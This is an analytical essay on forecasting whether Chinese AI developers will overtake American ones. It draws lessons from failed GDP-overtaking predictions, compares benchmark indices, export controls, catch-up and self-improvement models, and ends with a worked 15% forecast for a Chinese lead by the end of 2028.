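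Musk gave a probability for only one of his claims. In November 2025 he gave Grok 5 about a 10% chance of reaching artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Asked in September 2026 how close Grok 4.8 was to that goal, he replied that Grok 5 would reach it, but gave no probability.

His position also shows why computing power is a poor guide to who leads. According to a filing by SpaceX, which now owns xAI, the data centre that trains Grok 5 also supplies computing power to Anthropic under an agreement covering about 325,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic can use that capacity to stay ahead of xAI.

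### The position in December 2026

The strongest public models in December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, all from American companies. All three companies have stronger unreleased models. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. According to Counterpoint Research, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 were the only open-weight models that scored above 50 on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026, and the best one from outside China, by Nvidia, scored 38. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a stronger version of GLM-5.2, in August.

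The lag could now grow. In late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls on chips, China's still-developing chip industry and an American crackdown on distillation. Moonshot normally leaves about six months between major releases. It expects this to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Under Epoch's method, a longer wait between releases directly lengthens the lag.

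Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, prefers to count strong developers. America has three at the frontier, while China has a changing group of dozens, each strong enough to affect prices. The count is a reasonable measure of how well a country would cope if one company failed, but it doesn't show which country has the best model.

### Which forecasts have resolved

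| Forecast | Made | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Council: China keeps pace | 2017 | 2020 | Too vague to judge |
| State Council: China leads in some AI technologies | 2017 | 2025 | Met, but the target was easy |
| State Council: China is the main centre of AI innovation | 2017 | 2030 | Open, with no stated test |
| Lee: China's share in four kinds of AI | 2018 | 2023 | Too vague to judge |
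| Allen Institute: China leads in highly cited papers | 2019 | 2019–25 | Probably met |
| Allison and Schmidt: China could overtake | 2020 | About 2030 | Open, and conditional |
| Analysts: a Chinese model at Fable's level | By mid-2026 | Early 2027 | Came about six months early on some tests |
| Musk: release of Grok 5 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Failed |
| Musk: Grok 5 is best on every measure | 2025 | On release | Untested |
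| Musk: Grok 5 passes Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | By February 2027 | Open |

The State Council's 2025 target counts as met because it covered only "some" technologies and applications, and Chinese developers had reached the frontier in open-weight models by then. In November 2025 CAISI found that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at that frontier, though the best Chinese model still trailed the leading American ones. In 2017 Schmidt described the target as overall leadership by 2025, which China would have missed.

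Some forecasts specify a measure but still leave room for argument about whether they have come true. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese laboratory will overtake the American frontier on a major leaderboard, such as Arena or Artificial Analysis. K3's first place for website building would satisfy a loose reading, and so might DeepSeek-R1's brief tie in February 2025. But State of AI requires a first place that lasts long enough to change how the market sees the two countries. No Chinese model has achieved that on Artificial Analysis's overall index, where K3 reached only third.

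## What the GDP record teaches about forecasting AI leadership

People who forecast AI leadership can repeat most of the errors behind the failed predictions of when China's GDP would overtake America's. The table lists the six errors, starting with the most damaging, and the closest AI counterpart of each.

| Error in GDP forecasts | Counterpart in AI | Carries over? |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting the yuan to keep rising | Assuming that export controls and other policies stay the same | Yes |
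| Expecting more inflation in China than in America | None, because test scores have no price level | No |
| Underestimating American growth | Comparing future Chinese models with today's American ones | Yes |
| Projecting the recent past | Extending a trend from the latest release | Yes |
| Naming one year without a range | The same | Yes |
| Mixing PPP and nominal figures | Mixing test scores, computing power and revenue | Yes, and it matters more |

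### Choosing the measure first

Confusing PPP with nominal GDP mostly misled readers, but in AI the choice of measure can change the forecast itself. In July 2026, just after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the blogger scaling01 fitted trend lines to the scores of the best American and Chinese models on two indices.

| | Artificial Analysis index | Epoch AI index |
|---|---|---|
| K3's lag, judged by the nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 months | 4.4–5.3 months |
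| Chinese lag on the trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
| Chinese models overtake | Late 2027 | Never |

Artificial Analysis sets the weights in its index by hand, and agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the total. Epoch AI instead estimates how difficult each test is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. The blogger treats the first index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the second as a measure of general capability. Both are reasonable to forecast, as are PPP and nominal GDP. But if both trends continued, a forecast that China would "take the lead in AI in 2027" would be right on one index and wrong on the other.

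Developers also choose which measures to report. Moonshot published 35 test results for K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. None of the tests covered cybersecurity or long documents. A forecaster can avoid relying on a developer's choice of tests by naming the index, the date and the publisher before the results exist.

### Forecasting the components

In the 2010s, forecasts of China's real growth were nearly right, but the predicted overtaking dates were wrong because of the exchange rate. Forecasts of AI leadership based on computing power can go wrong in a similar way, because better software can make up for less computing power. Sytsma (2026), in the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, uses an estimate that recent progress in AI software is worth a doubling of computing power about every six months. On that estimate, a developer with a sixteenth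 of its rival's computing power needs four doublings, or about two years of software progress, to make up the difference.

Moonshot was in roughly that position with Kimi K2 Thinking, compared with OpenAI's GPT-5. Yet its model came out only three months after GPT-5 and trailed it on Epoch's index by only about four months of frontier progress. Unless the estimates of computing power are far off, better methods, learning from American models, or both made up for most of the difference in computing power.

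Chips, energy, talent, algorithms and money therefore each need a separate forecast. America has the advantage in chips and money today, but Chinese chips are improving. Gul reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model without any Nvidia hardware. Within weeks of its release in June 2026, the model was in the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Energy could slow both countries, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) names electricity grids and chip factories as possible limits on progress. Algorithms spread through papers, staff who change jobs and open-weight models, so a lead in them is hard to keep.

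The GDP ratio is exactly the product of five terms, but nobody has a similar identity for AI. A forecaster therefore can't use the components of AI leadership to calculate a date for a change in the lead, but can work out which component the date depends on most.

### Policy plays the part of the exchange rate

The yuan's value was the hardest part of the GDP forecasts to predict, and for AI the hardest part is probably government policy, especially American controls on chip exports. The nine-month lag that Ahmed reported as possible would be two months longer than the average since 2023. Looser controls could shorten the lag by a similar amount.

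Policy differs from the exchange rate because governments react to the gap itself. In July 2026, after a run of strong Chinese releases, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described American AI policy as at a crossroads. If a narrowing gap leads Washington to tighten its controls, the gap may widen again, and a forecast of overtaking could fail partly because officials believed it. Rules on releases may also hide part of the American lead. scaling01 suspected that American companies were holding back their most capable models because of legal uncertainty.

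The Economist let readers test a slowdown in China's growth but did not show them what would happen if the yuan stayed flat. An AI forecaster would make the same mistake by varying the pace of Chinese research while holding export controls fixed.

### Expecting the leader to keep moving

A lag in months usually measures how long ago the frontier was as good as the follower is now. The follower can take much longer than that to reach the current frontier. In July, K3 was about five months behind on Epoch's index. But scaling01 projected that Chinese models would not match Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026.

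Catching up can take longer than the lag suggests even if the leader stops completely. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying agreements to restrain AI, the follower's speed is

**speed = a + δ × G**

Here a is the follower's own progress, G is the gap, and δ × G is the progress that spreads to it from the leader. This second part shrinks as the gap closes. If the follower was keeping pace before the leader stopped, the catch-up time is the lag in months multiplied by

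**(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u**

where u is the progress from the leader divided by the follower's own progress, both measured at the start. If u is close to zero, the multiplier is 1 and a six-month lag takes six months to close. If u is 4, the multiplier is 5 × 1.61 ÷ 4, or about 2, and the same lag takes a year.

The paper uses a lag of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about a year, both proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If speeds otherwise stay constant, a six-month lag, the midpoint, implies that u is about 4, so roughly 80% of the follower's speed comes from the leader. Nobody has measured that share directly, but if the estimate is roughly right, Chinese developers would lose most of their present speed as the gap closed.

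The latest release also deserves less weight than it usually gets. When K3 came out, readers of scaling01's blog guessed that it would score 158–159 on Epoch's index, and a conversion from its Artificial Analysis score gave 158.3. A preliminary calculation from the test results gave 155.5. The first estimates were about three points too high, which is equivalent to more than two months of frontier progress.

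### Where AI differs from GDP

The gap between leading AI models can change much faster than the gap between two economies. Even at its pace of the 2000s, the ratio of China's GDP to America's would take more than three years to rise from 66% to 100%, while an AI gap can nearly close with one release. In July 2025, an updated version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, six points more than the April version. It trailed Grok 4, one of the best American models at the time, by about two points, a difference within the index's margin of error. Thirteen days later, OpenAI released GPT-5, which widened the gap to almost five points.

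A country has one GDP but many AI developers. Between December 2024 and November 2025, the top score on Epoch's index moved from OpenAI to Google, back to OpenAI and then to Google again. A forecast that America would stay ahead would have been right even though one that OpenAI would stay ahead would have failed.

The number of developers also affects the odds. If ten Chinese companies each had an independent 3% chance of producing the best model, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%. The true figure would be lower because their chances are not independent. They face the same chip controls and learn from the same American models. But Gul is right that China has no single point of failure.

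Poor countries also catch up by adopting technology, but slowly, closing about 1.3% of the gap a year in the OECD's model. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) found a faster rate in Arena ratings for categories such as coding and mathematics. For every additional ten points a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its next release gained an additional 4.8 points there. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because one covers whole economies over a year and the other covers single releases, but copying is much faster in AI.

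The field has become more crowded as a result. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth fell by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. Followers are getting closer, but that doesn't mean any of them will pass the leader. Raman and colleagues caution that their data cannot establish that competition on leaderboards caused the convergence.

**Secrecy.** AI companies keep stronger models than the ones they release, whereas no country hides a larger GDP from the IMF. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, and the public got the comparable Fable 5 in June, about three and a half months later. This practice may become more common. Of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 17 expected companies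 or governments to increasingly reserve the systems best at coding and research for internal use. Forecasts could then have different answers depending on whether they cover only public models or unreleased ones too.

### Whether a lead can feed itself

Pritchett and Summers forecast China's slowdown from the tendency of fast-growing economies to return to average growth. This tendency could fail to hold in AI if AI speeds up AI research, because the developer in front would also improve fastest.

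Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies advanced AI, sets out the logic for whole economies. If two economies grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between them never changes. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the bigger one pulls away. The essay uses the curve

**Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)**

where Y₀ is the starting size and k sets the speed. The same curve can describe AI capability. Suppose the leader starts at 1 and the follower at 0.8, with k at 1/24 and time in months.

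| Month | Leader | Follower | Leader ÷ follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 21 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

The follower is always six months behind, yet the leader's advantage grows from 25% to 200%. The gap in capability could therefore widen even if the lag in months stays constant, which is roughly what Epoch AI has measured since 2024. The curve reaches infinity in month 24, so no real process could follow it all the way.

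Some evidence suggests that the feedback has begun. Before each release, Anthropic asks its model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic also reports that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include OpenAI and Anthropic staff, cites this increase.

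Whether this leads to runaway growth depends largely on the returns to research effort, r. If r is above 1, each round of improvement speeds up the next, and if it is below 1, progress fades. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

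Several things could get in the way. Ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power, some tasks resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it. Anthropic reports that its models remain far behind people at choosing which problems to work on, and that the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

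Progress also depends on how long each round of self-improvement takes. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the time per round shrinks rapidly towards zero. He expects the fastest growth to end when developers can't shorten the rounds any further. But he also thinks self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, and it could do so even if growth fell well short of his extreme case.

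Even a fast-improving leader could lose its advantage if others could use its models. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Whitfill imagines that OpenAI uses each GPT model to build the next, up to GPT-8. A rival could then use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 without paying for the earlier steps. Commenters expected companies to keep their best models internal, though one thought someone would probably steal them.

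Forethought's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* treats copying as the strongest objection to its argument. It tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. A commenter on the LessWrong version disagrees, arguing that there would be far fewer leaks once AI systems do the research, because no human employees would know the secrets. In the commenter's view, a head start of years would then certainly be enough to outgrow the rest of the world, and a head start of months might be.

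Simulations have not settled the question. Sytsma modelled two competing economies with thousands of settings. The follower caught up in about 20% of the runs, and the gap widened in the other 80% or so. Among the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, 96% included AI that improved itself. But these results depend heavily on the settings. Sytsma drew the parameter for self-improvement evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and any value above zero makes the gap grow. More than 60% of the runs therefore assumed a self-reinforcing lead from the start, so the 80% is not an estimate of how likely such a lead is.

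The measurements so far are also mixed. The field on Arena has become more crowded. But according to scaling01, Anthropic's best models have been improving by about 25 points a year on Epoch's index, and Z.ai's by 16. Without Mythos Preview, Anthropic's figure drops to 18, so most of its advantage comes from a single model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that each company reports different statistics on research automation and that no common yardstick exists. A self-reinforcing lead is plausible enough to include in a forecast, but the evidence is too thin to make it the central case.

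### A worked forecast

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and a reader who disagrees with a weight can change it.

The forecasting question is whether the highest-scoring model on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 31 December 2028 will come from a developer based in China. The source is Epoch AI's published data as of 31 January 2029. Only models that the public could use by the end of 2028 count, and the model with the highest central estimate ranks first even if the margins of error overlap.

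**The base rate.** American models had the top score at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025, and 2026 will almost certainly be the same. Zero Chinese leads in four years does not mean a probability of zero. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one success and one failure to the record:

(0 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2) ≈ 17%

Counting 16 quarters instead of four years gives 1 ÷ 18, or about 6%. But the quarters are not really independent, and four years is a short record, so 10% is a reasonable starting point.

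Chinese models are catching up on one index but not the other, and American companies may stop releasing their best models. To adjust for trend, the table gives each possible path a weight and a chance that a Chinese model will be ahead on the forecast's target date.

| Path to the end of 2028 | Weight | Chance of a Chinese lead | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lag stays at several months or grows | 70% | 3% | 2% |
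| Chinese models draw level | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| American companies keep their best models private | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Total | 100% | | 15% |

If the two countries draw level, the leader on a given day depends mostly on who released a model last, which is why the estimate is 50%. A self-reinforcing American lead falls under the first path, unless the companies also stop releasing their best models.

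The forecast is 15%, with a range of 10% to 22%. The range comes from varying the weight on drawing level, the weight that depends most on policy. If strict chip controls cut that weight to 10%, the total falls to about 10%. If looser controls raise it to 35%, the total rises to about 22%. In both cases, the weight on the first path changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

**When to revise.** Rules set in advance make it harder to overreact to a surprising release:

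- Review the forecast every January and July, not after each new model.
- If a Chinese model has stayed within two points of the leader for 60 days, double the odds, which raises 15% to 26%.
- If the Chinese lag is above nine months at two reviews in a row, halve the odds, which lowers 15% to 8%.
- If either government makes a major change to its rules on chips or model releases, set the weights again.

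Neither Qwen3 in July 2025 nor K3 a year later would have triggered the second rule. Qwen3 was slightly more than two points behind for less than two weeks, and K3 was more than four points behind Fable 5. The probability should also fall slowly if the gap stays the same, because Chinese models will have less time left to close it.

### The cost of being wrong

A government that accepts the 15% estimate can use it to decide how much to spend on preparing. If being overtaken would cost $100 billion and preparation would prevent all of that loss, preparing is worth up to $15 billion. Officials who treat the overtaking as certain could justify spending nearly $100 billion, and officials who dismiss it would spend nothing.

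In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that within a decade at most, the GDP of the countries leading in AI would "trounce" that of the others. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) examines whether AI could separate rich and poor economies as the Industrial Revolution did, and describes government efforts to secure American dominance in AI.

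Acting on a forecast that one country will overtake another can do harm even if the overtaking never comes. Forethought's essay notes that a ban on selling American AI services abroad would cut the companies' revenue and could send their customers to Chinese rivals. Chan and colleagues warn that if a country seemed about to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, its rivals might threaten it or take pre-emptive action. A forecast of such a lead could provoke the same response even if it was wrong.

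The nine failed GDP dates are a weak reason to dismiss the next prediction about AI, since most of them failed because of an assumption about the yuan that has no bearing on AI. Ignoring the GDP forecasts was also fairly safe, because the ratio of China's GDP to America's changes slowly enough to give years of warning, whereas AI may give much less. In Sytsma's simulations, a follower could take strong measures to slow the leader's research and its access to hardware. If the follower waited until the leader's income was five times its own, these measures prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12% of cases with it. Acting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%.
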